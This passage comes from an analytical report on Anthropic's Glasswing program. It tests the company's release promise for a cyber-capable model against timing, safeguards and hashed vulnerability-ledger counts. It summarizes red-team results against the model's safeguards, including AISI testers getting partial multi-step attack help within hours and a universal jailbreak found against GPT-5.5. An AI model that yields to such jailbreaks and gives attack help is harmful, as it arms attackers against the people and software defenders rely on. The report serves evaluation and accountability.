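| Firefox 147: writes a full working exploit from known crashes | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

A trigger of 80% on CyberGym would separate the models by only a few points, so a slightly better prompt could raise Opus 4.8's score above it. A trigger of 50% on the Firefox test leaves a wide gap on both sides, but it would not work forever. Mozilla has fixed the flaws, and once explanations of them reach the training data, a model could pass from memory. Someone would have to keep replacing the flaws with new ones and keep those private.

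Whoever checks the promise should preferably not be the developer. The Norwegian research laboratory Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results in the card. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test systems or on versions of the model that the public cannot use. Simula adds that this is common across the industry and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google on some points.

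### Scoring companies from their own documents

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, show how much an outsider can test when a promise lacks most of these parts. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed up to eight commitments, including testing models for dangerous behavior, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model). The commitments had no criteria for success, so the researchers made their own by dividing the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original wording.

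This gave 480 pairs of company and indicator. Two of the researchers scored each pair independently, citing a source and a quotation, and the whole team settled disagreements. They used only what the companies had published up to December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. The two scorers agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the commitments, which suggests that even diligent readers can differ on how to score a vague promise.

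The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Protecting model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17%. The paper also gives this figure as 23%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has a zero in the introduction and full marks in the table of scores. Readers can trace errors like this because the researchers published every score. Most of the companies published less to support their own claims.

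A zero in this study means that the search found too little public evidence. The company may have broken its promise, or kept it without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights or watches for disloyal staff. So 17% is a fairly good estimate of how much companies let outsiders see, but a poor estimate of how many protect their weights.

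Outsiders can also give companies too much credit. The commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images scored highest, at 92%, but half of the companies satisfied it largely because they made no models that generate audio or images. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, so a company with a good communications team could score well.

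Wang and colleagues make three recommendations. Commitments should be precise, stating the goal and what evidence would be enough to show it has been met. They should be targeted at particular companies or at one layer of the supply chain, since it makes little sense to ask a firm that hardly develops models to guard its model weights. And they should allow public verification, for example through a report six months later on what each company did, including what it would not have done without the promise. The August 2026 letter on cyber defense addresses AI developers separately from security companies, but it would not meet the other two recommendations. The scores stop well before Glasswing and Daybreak, so they are evidence only of how companies documented earlier promises.

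### Choosing what to measure

A promise's evidence clause also needs the right numbers. These fall into four kinds, and a company can improve any of them without helping defenders much.

| Kind of metric | Who holds the data | How to improve the figure without helping defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as credits spent | The developer, in its billing records; each customer knows its own share | Raise list prices, or give credits to large firms that would have paid anyway |
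| Timing, such as days of head start | The developer, in its access logs; each defender knows its own first day; everyone knows the release date | Give a handful of firms access very early, count from their first day, and admit the rest just before release |
| Outputs, such as flaws patched | The developer and its partners for findings; maintainers for fixes; CVE records show some of both | Count minor flaws or unconfirmed candidate findings, or divide one flaw into several |
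| Outcomes, such as attacks prevented | Nobody in full; victims, insurers, security firms and governments hold fragments | Compare with an unusually bad period, or take credit for any fall in attacks |

Inputs, such as the dollar value of credits used, are the easiest to audit but can be the most misleading. In June Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 for its partners and cut the price of a million output tokens from $125 to $50. A partner that did as much scanning as before would have used 60% less in credits, which would have made Anthropic's contribution look smaller by the same proportion. Tokens used would be a better measure than dollars, and the number of organizations that used the model every week would be better still.

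A company's output figures depend heavily on which stage it counts. On May 22 Anthropic wrote that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The same day, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which covers open-source software, listed 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to 281 projects and 97 patches that Anthropic knew of. Of these, 88 had a CVE record or an advisory on the code-hosting site GitHub. These numbers can all be true, since the first includes partners' private code. A promise to "find and fix" flaws would let the company quote any of them.

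The number of patches is closest to what defenders need, but it depends on maintainers whom the developer does not control. A promise of 1,000 patches could do harm if it led a lab to press volunteers to accept hasty fixes. It seems better for a developer to promise the inputs and timing it controls, and to promise only to report the outputs at each stage. Outcomes are unsuitable for a promise because an attack that never happened leaves no record. Researchers have to estimate the effect, and they need the data on inputs, timing and outputs to do it.

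### How long was Glasswing's head start?

Timing looks like the simplest of the four. Anthropic announced Glasswing on April 7 and released Fable 5 on June 9, 63 days later. The disclosure window at the time was 90 days, so a maintainer who received a report on April 7 could have left the flaw unpatched until July 6 without missing the deadline. That is nearly four weeks after the public got a model of the same class. The organizations that joined on June 2 had at most 7 days before the release.

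But both ends of the count can be disputed. In April Anthropic wrote that many partners had already used Mythos Preview "for several weeks". If several means three, these partners started around March 17 and had 84 days. If it means four, they had 91, just over the disclosure window. So whether the earliest partners had a full 90 days depends on what "several" means, and Anthropic could replace that word with a date from its logs.

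The end of a head start is harder to date, because a rival can end it by releasing a comparable model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public around April 23, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) rated it highly, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If that counts as catching up, Glasswing partners had a head start of about 16 days. But GPT-5.5 completed only 34% of the steps on ExploitBench, half of Mythos Preview's score and less than Opus 4.8's. It also had safeguards, although AISI found a universal jailbreak that bypassed them for every malicious cyber request it tried.

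The count could instead run until an open-weight model catches up, because nobody can keep safeguards on such a model. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate a lag of about eight months, so the head start would last about 240 days, until early December. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, which means December at the earliest. These are forecasts about typical lags. To end the count on an actual date, a promise would have to name the test that the other model must pass.

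The safeguards on Fable 5 complicate the count further. The head start on general capabilities ended on June 9, but the head start on cyber capabilities, which is the one defenders care about, continued if the blocks held.

The release did not last long. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed on, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, so partners presumably still had Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a set of US organizations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved this on June 26. Fable 5 returned on July 1, while Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for other partners, including foreign ones. The public therefore got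 its restricted version back before those partners regained Mythos 5, the reverse of the intended order.

| Count starts | Count ends | Head start in days |
|---|---|---|
| About March 10: early partners' use, if "several weeks" means four | June 9: Fable 5 released | 91 |
| About March 17: the same, if it means three | June 9: Fable 5 released | 84 |
| April 7: Glasswing announced | About April 23: GPT-5.5 released | About 16 |
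| April 7 | June 9: Fable 5 released | 63 |
| April 7 | July 1: Fable 5 restored | 85 |
| April 7 | Early December: open-weight models catch up, at an eight-month lag | About 240 |
| June 2: expansion announced | June 9: Fable 5 released | 7 at most |
| June 2 | July 1: Fable 5 restored | 29 at most |

A company could honestly publish almost any of these figures, so the promise has to specify the two events in advance. The start should be the day a stated number of defenders have access, not the day the first one does.

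A rough estimate of how many days would be enough is the disclosure window plus the time organizations take to install patches. With a 90-day window and Verizon's median patching time of 43 days, the total is 133 days. Every version of the count that ends with Fable 5 falls well short of that. With the 30-day window that Anthropic will use for serious flaws from January 2027, the total is 73 days. Both totals are on the low side, because half of patches take longer than the median.

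### Did Anthropic meet its release condition?

A minimum number of days would not be enough by itself, because a model may still be too dangerous to release when those days have passed. Anthropic made general release conditional on "highly robust safeguards", which it had not yet developed on June 2. On June 9 it announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

It published a lot of evidence on the same day. According to the system card, a probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, and the two together determine whether to block the conversation. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. That shows the blocks usually work in the easy case, when a user makes no effort to avoid them.

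Several groups of outsiders tried the hard one:

- An external partner, which Anthropic does not name, sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none.
- Participants in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding weaknesses, spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In the public half of the bounty they attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself.
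- Testers at AISI needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably make it complete a long one.

AISI described its findings as interim, from a "compressed testing window", and was still testing when Anthropic released the model. It also warned against judging the safeguards' relative strength by the hours it needed.

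The closest thing to a pass mark is Anthropic's statement in the system card that it did not expect perfect safeguards but expected them to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The safeguards failed within hours if any harmful answer counts as a failure, but they had held up so far if only a universal jailbreak counts, though AISI's reported work covers barely several days. Karnofsky's primer describes a stricter approach, in which an outside team certifies safeguards only if it tries to get dangerous behavior and fails. Given AISI's results, these safeguards would not have been certified. However failure is defined, Anthropic's expectation is a weak test because the company published it together with the results, not before them.

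Later events don't settle the matter either. The export controls followed a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify some vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic replied that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, the US government's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. As of the end of June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

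On this evidence, Fable 5 probably gave attackers little that they could not already get from Opus 4.8. That is a judgment about the safeguards, but no one can say whether Anthropic kept its promise, because "highly robust" had no agreed definition on June 2 against which to judge the release on June 9. Reasonable people can also disagree about how much a partial jailbreak matters and whether a few days of testing can stand in for the months that criminals will have.

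Anthropic has since begun drafting a common way to grade jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and in August it proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4, as SecurityBrief UK reported. This scale could serve as a pass mark. The grade depends on how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on added capability if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. People still have to assign the grades, so it matters who they are.

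The forum post *Proposal* suggests giving that role to the defenders. A standard group of organizations would get early access to each new model and regularly publish their views on whether it was safe to release. At first the reports would be advisory, but later a release might need approval from a supermajority of the group. This would create a public record with little effort. But early access is valuable, and a security company that has it may be slow to call the model safe to release to its competitors. A commenter also objects that the "trusted" organizations will mostly be already powerful. The defenders know best whether they have finished patching, but outside testers with no stake in who gets early access are better placed to grade the safeguards.

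In June, Anthropic gave governments a larger role by promising designated US partners "expanded early access" to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. The promise identifies who must get access, but it loosely defines which models qualify, sets no minimum number of days for early access, and doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing what the government finds.

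### The June promise, rewritten

Anthropic's June 2 statement amounts to a promise not to make Mythos-level cyber capabilities generally available until the company has highly robust safeguards. A testable version for a future model might read as follows, though a developer could reasonably choose different numbers.

1. Trigger: this promise applies to any model that, with safeguards off, writes a full working exploit in at least 50% of trials on a private browser test run by a named outside laboratory.
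2. Duty: the developer will give defenders the model with its cyber safeguards lifted, and enough free use to scan their main codebases once.
3. Beneficiaries: at least 150 organizations will have access, including at least 50 utilities, hospitals or volunteer-run software projects.
4. Minimum head start: general release will come no sooner than 75 days after the 150th organization first uses the model.
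5. Release condition: two outside teams will each attack the final safeguards for at least 14 days. On release day, no jailbreak that either team grades CJS-3 or above will remain unfixed.
6. Evidence: on release day the developer will publish the trigger score, the date on which each tenth organization first used the model, and both teams' own summaries. Ninety days later it will publish tokens used and the numbers of flaws confirmed, reported and patched.
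7. Exceptions: the developer may shorten the head start if another company releases a model that meets the same trigger, or suspend access if a government orders it to. It will publish the reason and the date within seven days.
8. Decider: the laboratory rules on the trigger, the two teams rule on the safeguards, and an auditor checks the access dates against the developer's logs.

Fable 5 would have failed this version. Even if all the June newcomers had used the model on June 2, the 75 days would have run until August 16, and AISI had not finished testing when the model came out. Anthropic could object, with some justification, that the delay would have kept a useful model from ordinary customers because of hacking skills that its safeguards mostly blocked. It could address that by promising a shorter minimum, say 30 days, for a release that blocks cybersecurity requests. Fable 5 would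 have missed that minimum too, by at least 23 days.

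## Can a lab prove what its model found without revealing it, and do the published figures add up?

When a lab reports what its model has found, most of the flaws are usually still unpatched, and a list of them would help attackers. Anthropic therefore keeps a public ledger of sealed entries. A new entry reveals nothing about the flaw, but when Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that it hasn't changed them since making the entry. Anthropic was already publishing sealed codes for unpatched flaws when it launched Glasswing in April, according to TechSpot. The ledger opened on May 22 and covers only flaws that Anthropic has found in open-source software.

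The sealing method is sound. The counts published with it deserve more suspicion, because they come from Anthropic's own records, and the company's dashboard and ledger give different totals for the flaws maintainers have fixed.

### How an entry works

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the procedure, which has five steps:

1. Claude produces a candidate finding. One of six outside security firms may reproduce it and rate its severity, or Anthropic may send it straight to the maintainers.
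2. Anthropic writes the finding up as a JSON document, a text file with labeled fields. These include the project, the type of bug, its location in the code, a description, the steps to reproduce it, and the severity ratings available so far.
3. Anthropic runs the document through a standard function called SHA-3-512, which produces a hash, a code of 128 characters. It publishes the hash with a commitment date and nothing else.
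4. After sending the report to the maintainers, Anthropic adds the entry's status, the date of discovery and the severity ratings.
5. When the disclosure window closes, it adds the finding's identifier, the project and the type of bug, and publishes the JSON document.

Anyone can then download the document, compute its hash on a laptop and compare the result with the ledger. A single extra space would change the hash, so Anthropic specifies the exact format, with the fields in sorted order and no spaces between them. The document also contains a hash of the file that demonstrates the flaw, so Anthropic can't swap that file later either.

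Nobody knows how to recover a document from its SHA-3-512 hash. Someone who has only the hash can guess at the document and check whether the guess produces the same hash, but the guess has to be right to the last comma. That is hopeless for several paragraphs of technical description, so the hash hides the document. It also binds Anthropic to the document, because nobody knows how to make two different documents with the same hash. If Anthropic sealed a report of a minor bug in May, it can't produce a report of a serious one in August and claim that this was the report it sealed.

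A hash hides a document only if the document is hard to guess. This matters if a lab wants to use hashes for other parts of a defense-first release commitment, such as the date each defender first used the model. If a document contained only "Cisco, April 7", an outsider could hash every combination of 200 likely companies and 100 possible dates and find the match among the 20,000 results in under a second. The usual fix is to add a long random number to each document before hashing it, and reveal the number later with the document. A lab could then publish hashes of its access dates on release day and reveal the dates a year later.

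### Omissions, dates and false alarms

A hash proves that whoever published it had a particular document, but not that the document is correct. A mistaken bug report still passes the hash check.

The ledger also doesn't prove that Anthropic entered everything, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. In November it had 7,349 entries, while Claude had produced 37,966 candidates, so about 30,600 had no entry. A more awkward omission was a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, the only CVE named in Anthropic's first report on Glasswing. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that this flaw was not in the ledger in June. It is on Anthropic's November list.

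Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, and has followed Glasswing since April. VulnCheck benefits if customers think Anthropic's records are unreliable. But most of Garrity's figures are simple counts that others can repeat, and the disputes are mainly about how to interpret them.

A dishonest lab could also seal several versions of a claim and later open only the convenient one. Anthropic's rules partly guard against this, because the company never removes a hash and marks dropped entries as withdrawn or duplicate. However, if it drops an entry before opening it, the public sees only the hash and the date. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 419 withdrawn entries and 1,654 duplicates in November, or 28% of the ledger. (A table in the same post has 1,670 duplicates.) Many of these may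 stay sealed for good. The reason is probably innocent, since editing a finding creates a new hash and Claude often found the same bug more than once, but outsiders can't confirm it.

The dates are weaker still. Anthropic has changed its description of the ledger since May, and the newer wording promises less:

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings covered | "every finding we've disclosed" that is still in its disclosure window | "findings we have reported or plan to report" |
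| When the hash appears | "immediately", once an outside firm has validated the finding | Not stated |
| Commitment date | "can be proved without revealing its content" | "comes from our records", and can be earlier than the hash |

The May column combines the dashboard's original text with Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger*. The November wording at least matches what happened. Garrity found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by September, so the hash of a finding that a firm validated in June could not have appeared "immediately". Garrity also noticed that an entry's stated reveal date was not the day it opened.

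This matters when two parties find the same flaw. In September, 18 of the opened entries described flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier case, the security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic may have found some of these flaws independently and earlier, but it can't convince anyone who doubts that with a commitment date from its own records.

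### Outside dates, a public log and random checks

An independent timestamp would prevent backdating. The lab sends each hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result without seeing the document. Anyone can later check that the document existed by then. A timestamp shows only the latest date the document could have been created, so a lab could still find a flaw in March and wait until June to timestamp the document. Maintainers' inboxes are better evidence of when a report arrived.

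A lab could use an append-only public log to prevent quiet deletions. Each batch of entries comes with a hash computed from those entries and the previous batch's hash. If the lab removes or alters an old entry, every later hash changes, and anyone who saved a copy can see the difference.

Anthropic does part of this by publishing a hash of the data behind each dated version of its dashboard. Readers can use it to check the page against the data file, but Anthropic doesn't describe any link between one version and the next. Outsiders can partly make up for that by keeping copies. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, told a security mailing list on May 23 that the ledger had up to 1,611 entries. Anthropic can't edit that message, so it is a small independent record of the ledger on its second day.

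Neither remedy shows whether the sealed documents are true, so an auditor would have to open some. If 5% of the entries were faulty, the chance that 59 random entries would all be sound is 0.95^59, or about 4.9%. An auditor who opens 59 random entries and finds no fault can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the entries are faulty. The size of the ledger hardly affects the sample needed. To show that fewer than 1% are faulty, the auditor would need to open 299 entries. To allow for one fault and still support the 5% claim, the auditor would need to open 93.

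Even if all 59 sampled entries are sound, a few hundred others could still be bad, since 5% of 7,349 is 367. The auditor also has to be the one who chooses the entries, after the lab has closed that version of the ledger, and should define a fault in advance. Computing a hash takes a moment, but deciding whether a report describes a real vulnerability takes "hours to days", according to *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk by the lead developer of the data transfer tool curl (Stenberg, 2026). At one working day each, 59 reports would take one person about 12 weeks.

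An auditor can't discover a finding the lab never entered by opening entries. To catch omissions, the auditor has to start from other records, such as maintainers' inboxes or the lab's internal list of candidates, and check whether each finding has an entry, which requires more access than the public has.

### The counts, from candidate to patch

Anthropic's dashboard has the following totals for November 2, shown here beside those from May:

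| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without a firm's review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched 12.4% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6.1% (97 of 1,596) in May. The flaws patched by November were only 1.7% of all candidates, mostly because so few candidates have been checked. The share of reported flaws is the fairer measure of progress on fixes, since maintainers can't patch flaws they haven't heard about.

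The improvement is probably a little smaller than it looks. Three of Anthropic's totals, including the number of reported flaws, fell between October and November because Anthropic found that many reports duplicated its other findings and stopped counting them. Anthropic was right to make this correction and explained it openly. But the May total presumably contained some duplicates too, and if the 1,654 duplicates were still counted in November, the patched share would be about 9%. The November figures also include flaws found by other Claude models, while the May figures covered only Mythos Preview.

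The stages don't form a simple funnel either, because most reports are sent without review by the outside firms. In May, Anthropic said it sent these reports at maintainers' request. In November, it said only that it "also" does this when maintainers ask, so it may send some unasked.

The backlog of flaws that the firms have confirmed but Anthropic has not reported is growing. In May the firms had confirmed 1,726, and Anthropic had reported 467 after their review, leaving 1,259. By November, 4,147 were left. Some of these are duplicates or already known, and Anthropic may have sent others directly, so the true backlog is smaller. But Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Its disclosure deadlines run from the date of the report, so they do not apply to unreported flaws, however serious.

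Human review is the main constraint. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. In June, Garrity estimated that clearing the backlog would take about 2.4 years at the pace so far. At the average pace between May and November, about 21 reports a day, the remaining candidates would take more than four years, even if Claude found nothing new. Review will rule out many of them, which would shorten the queue, but Claude was adding about 90 candidates a day.

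In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. First, most reports were still early in the 90-day window. Second, some maintainers had patched flaws without an advisory, so Anthropic had to look for the fixes with Claude and was probably missing some. Third, its reports were adding to the work of people who were already overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to the early reports, all of which passed 90 days by August 20. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from those early reports, about 60% of the flaws in them would still be unpatched, though duplicates may account for part of this.

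The overload explanation has become more convincing. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of reports in May but only 71% in November. Over the same period, Anthropic's report total grew more than six times as fast as its patch total.

### 217 fixes or 629?

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's count of 217 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 on the same date. The two figures come from different parts of Anthropic's site. VulnCheck counted ledger entries with the status "fixed", and the dashboard counts flaws "patched upstream". DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) printed both figures and warned readers not to confuse them.

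Garrity compared the two figures in September. The table also compares the ledger counts from Garrity's June and November posts with the dashboard's totals at the time, and the gap grows from each date to the next.

| Date of Garrity's post | Patched, on the dashboard | Fixed, in the ledger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | 97 | 27 | 70 |
| September 8 | 421 | 202 | 219 |
| November 9 | 629 | 217 | 412 |

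Anthropic's definitions explain some of this. On the dashboard, Anthropic counts a patch once it has landed after the report, whether or not the maintainer replied. In the ledger, it reveals the project only when the disclosure window closes, and its policy was generally to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. If an entry is marked "fixed" only when the project is revealed, recent patches would be counted on the dashboard but not in the ledger, which could account for the whole gap in June.

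The normal 45-day wait can't account for the gap in November. The dashboard already listed 421 patched flaws by September 8, so the wait had ended for all of them by October 23. Yet on November 2 the ledger marked only 217 entries as fixed, which left at least 204 patched flaws without a "fixed" entry. Anthropic can extend the wait in unusual cases, but more than 200 extensions would be a lot.

Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" but not "fixed", so the rest is partly guesswork. Most likely, the company updates its totals faster than it opens individual entries. It admitted in November that some serious flaws were still unpublished after their deadline. VulnCheck also suspects that a bug in the ledger inflates the number of entries marked "disclosed", and some patched flaws may be among them. Another possible explanation is fixes that Claude found by scanning code, with no advisory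 to confirm them.

So 629 is probably closer to the number of flaws maintainers have fixed, and 217 to the number of fixes an outsider can look up in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026) reached a similar view in *Glasswing* after comparing VulnCheck's analysis with the dashboard. Cornelißen also has an interest here, as the operator of a small AI scanning project. That project has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and by its own count maintainers have fixed 80% of them.

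VulnCheck's description of 7,349 findings as "made public" is also misleading, because most of those entries are still sealed. However, one of Anthropic's totals closely matches the ledger. Subtracting withdrawn and duplicate entries from the ledger leaves 5,276, which is 189 more than the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported. In September, Anthropic had 191 entries that were sealed but not yet reported, which could explain the difference.

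The lists of advisories have been less consistent. In September Garrity found 82 CVEs in the main ledger but 70 in Anthropic's separate CVE list, and 77 GitHub advisories in one but 49 in the other. Outsiders can't use the dashboard's current total of 733 identifiers to check the patches, because it includes flaws without a patch, and a single flaw can have both kinds of identifier. VulnCheck, which also searches public advisories and Linux code changes, has found 442 CVEs that it attributes to Anthropic, compared with 230 on the dashboard, so outsiders who know where to look can currently find more than Anthropic lists.

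The deadlines were needlessly hard to check. On June 9 Garrity counted ten sealed entries past the 90-day limit and 168 more that would reach it within 30 days. The ledger didn't change until late summer, so none of the 168 opened there on time. It is unclear whether this broke the policy, because the policy allowed extensions and exceptions. In it, Anthropic also promised details after 90 days or after a patch, "whichever comes first", but then described a 45-day wait after the patch. Its new policy keeps both statements, with shorter periods, so an outsider still can't calculate which day an entry should open.

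### How serious were the flaws?

Anthropic's public announcements have emphasized high- and critical-severity flaws, and Claude supplies the first severity rating. In September Garrity looked at the ledger entries that had ratings from both Claude and the project's maintainers. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

The comparison covers a limited group of findings, because maintainers' ratings usually come from published advisories. But Anthropic deserves credit for making the comparison possible. It normally includes Claude's original rating in the sealed document, so it can't quietly lower that rating when the maintainers disagree.

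Anthropic's explanation is that maintainers apply rules specific to their project, which Claude doesn't have. A flaw that is serious in principle may be harmless in practice because no attacker can reach the code. This seems right, but it means a count of "high-severity" flaws based on Claude's ratings overstates the number that maintainers would consider urgent.

The dashboard's comparison of Claude's severity grades with the outside firms' is much more flattering. The grades matched exactly for 88% of 1,868 findings. Claude rated 1,430 findings high or critical, and the firms agreed on 1,373 of them, or 96%. In May the equivalent figure was 69%. The firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had confirmed that 1,587 of the flaws Claude rated high or critical were real, but that only 1,094 of those were high or critical.

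Claude may have become better at rating severity. But the November comparison includes only findings in the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and the company reports serious flaws first. If a firm downgrades a finding, Anthropic is less likely to report it soon, and it may never enter the comparison. The 96% is therefore weak evidence about the candidates still waiting.

The dashboard's "true positive rate" of 94.2% has a similar limitation. It applies only to the 6,376 findings that the firms reviewed, about 17% of all candidates. The rate rose while duplicates and withdrawals increased, which VulnCheck finds odd, but this is consistent with Anthropic's definition. Anthropic counts duplicates as true positives, along with real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The rate therefore measures how often Claude describes a real bug, not how often a report leads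 to a security fix.

### The view from curl

Curl, which has billions of installations, shows the difference between a real bug and a vulnerability. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's model had reported five "confirmed" flaws. After hours of checking, only one proved to be a vulnerability, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms.

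A community search afterwards led to a release that fixed 18 more flaws in curl, including one that was 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Four were of medium severity and 14 were low. Anthropic later found a more significant flaw, which curl fixed in October, and Stenberg credited the company.

At the end of October curl joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's new free service for open-source projects. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as an optional fast track that sends projects reports no human has reviewed. It is meant for teams that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. On November 5 curl received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Claude rated one of the vulnerabilities medium severity and the rest low.

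VulnCheck's analysis came out four days later, when curl had rejected 19 of the 34 reports it had published, accepted six as low-severity and not yet assessed nine. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, has the final result for all 45:

| Curl's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
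| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified something real, which is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, though the measures and samples differ. Anthropic's high rate and curl's low one can both be accurate, since Anthropic counts bugs that fall outside a project's own definition of a security problem and curl doesn't.

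Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. He also thought they were too long and that most of the proposed patches needed more human work. As of November 18, eleven of the bugs had not been fixed. Stenberg may reconsider taking part if future reports are equally trivial.

The 11% is not a reliable estimate for the whole ledger. Curl is among the most heavily audited code in the world, the project had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, and Claude had rated nearly all of these flaws low. In a separate test, penetration testers examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner, across 48 projects. Anthropic reported that 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source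 maintainers*, also quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who found Anthropic's reports as good as those from people and sometimes better.

Curl's verdicts are unusually good evidence because the project published them. Since October 26 it has handled reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so anyone can read each of the 45 claims, the discussion and the decision. Few projects could do this with serious flaws, but for minor ones it lets outsiders check the lab's accuracy without relying on the lab.

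### Flaws with no ledger

Most of the largest figures from Glasswing have no public entries to support them. The ten thousand serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic announced in May were mostly in its partners' own software. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic also reported that companies using Claude Security had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That figure is plausible because these companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers, but outsiders can't confirm it from the open-source ledger.

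In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found "something fishy about the data" and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while almost none of the flaws had patches. The low number of patches for the open-source flaws now looks easier to explain, because Anthropic can find bugs much faster than people can check and fix them. His complaint still applies to the partners' flaws.

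The danger from unpatched flaws justifies withholding their details but not their hashes, because a hash reveals nothing attackers can use. Partners could publish hashes of their findings, as Anthropic does. A company might not want customers to know that it has 400 serious bugs, but Anthropic could pool the entries from all its partners so that the public would see only the total.

In June, Garrity described Anthropic as the first organization doing this work "publicly enough to examine". Google's partial equivalent is Project Zero's early notices, which name the vendor and product soon after a report, while Anthropic keeps the project secret until the window closes. But the notices contain no sealed copy of the findings, so outsiders can't use them later to verify what Google knew at the time. OpenAI's August total for Patch the Planet counts projects under review rather than flaws.

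## Did early access make software safer?

Anthropic's totals don't show how many flaws the same firms would have found without Glasswing. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, estimated this in November 2026 using only public records. On this evidence, early access probably led large firms to find and fix many more flaws, but nobody has yet shown that it led to fewer attacks.

### How the comparison works

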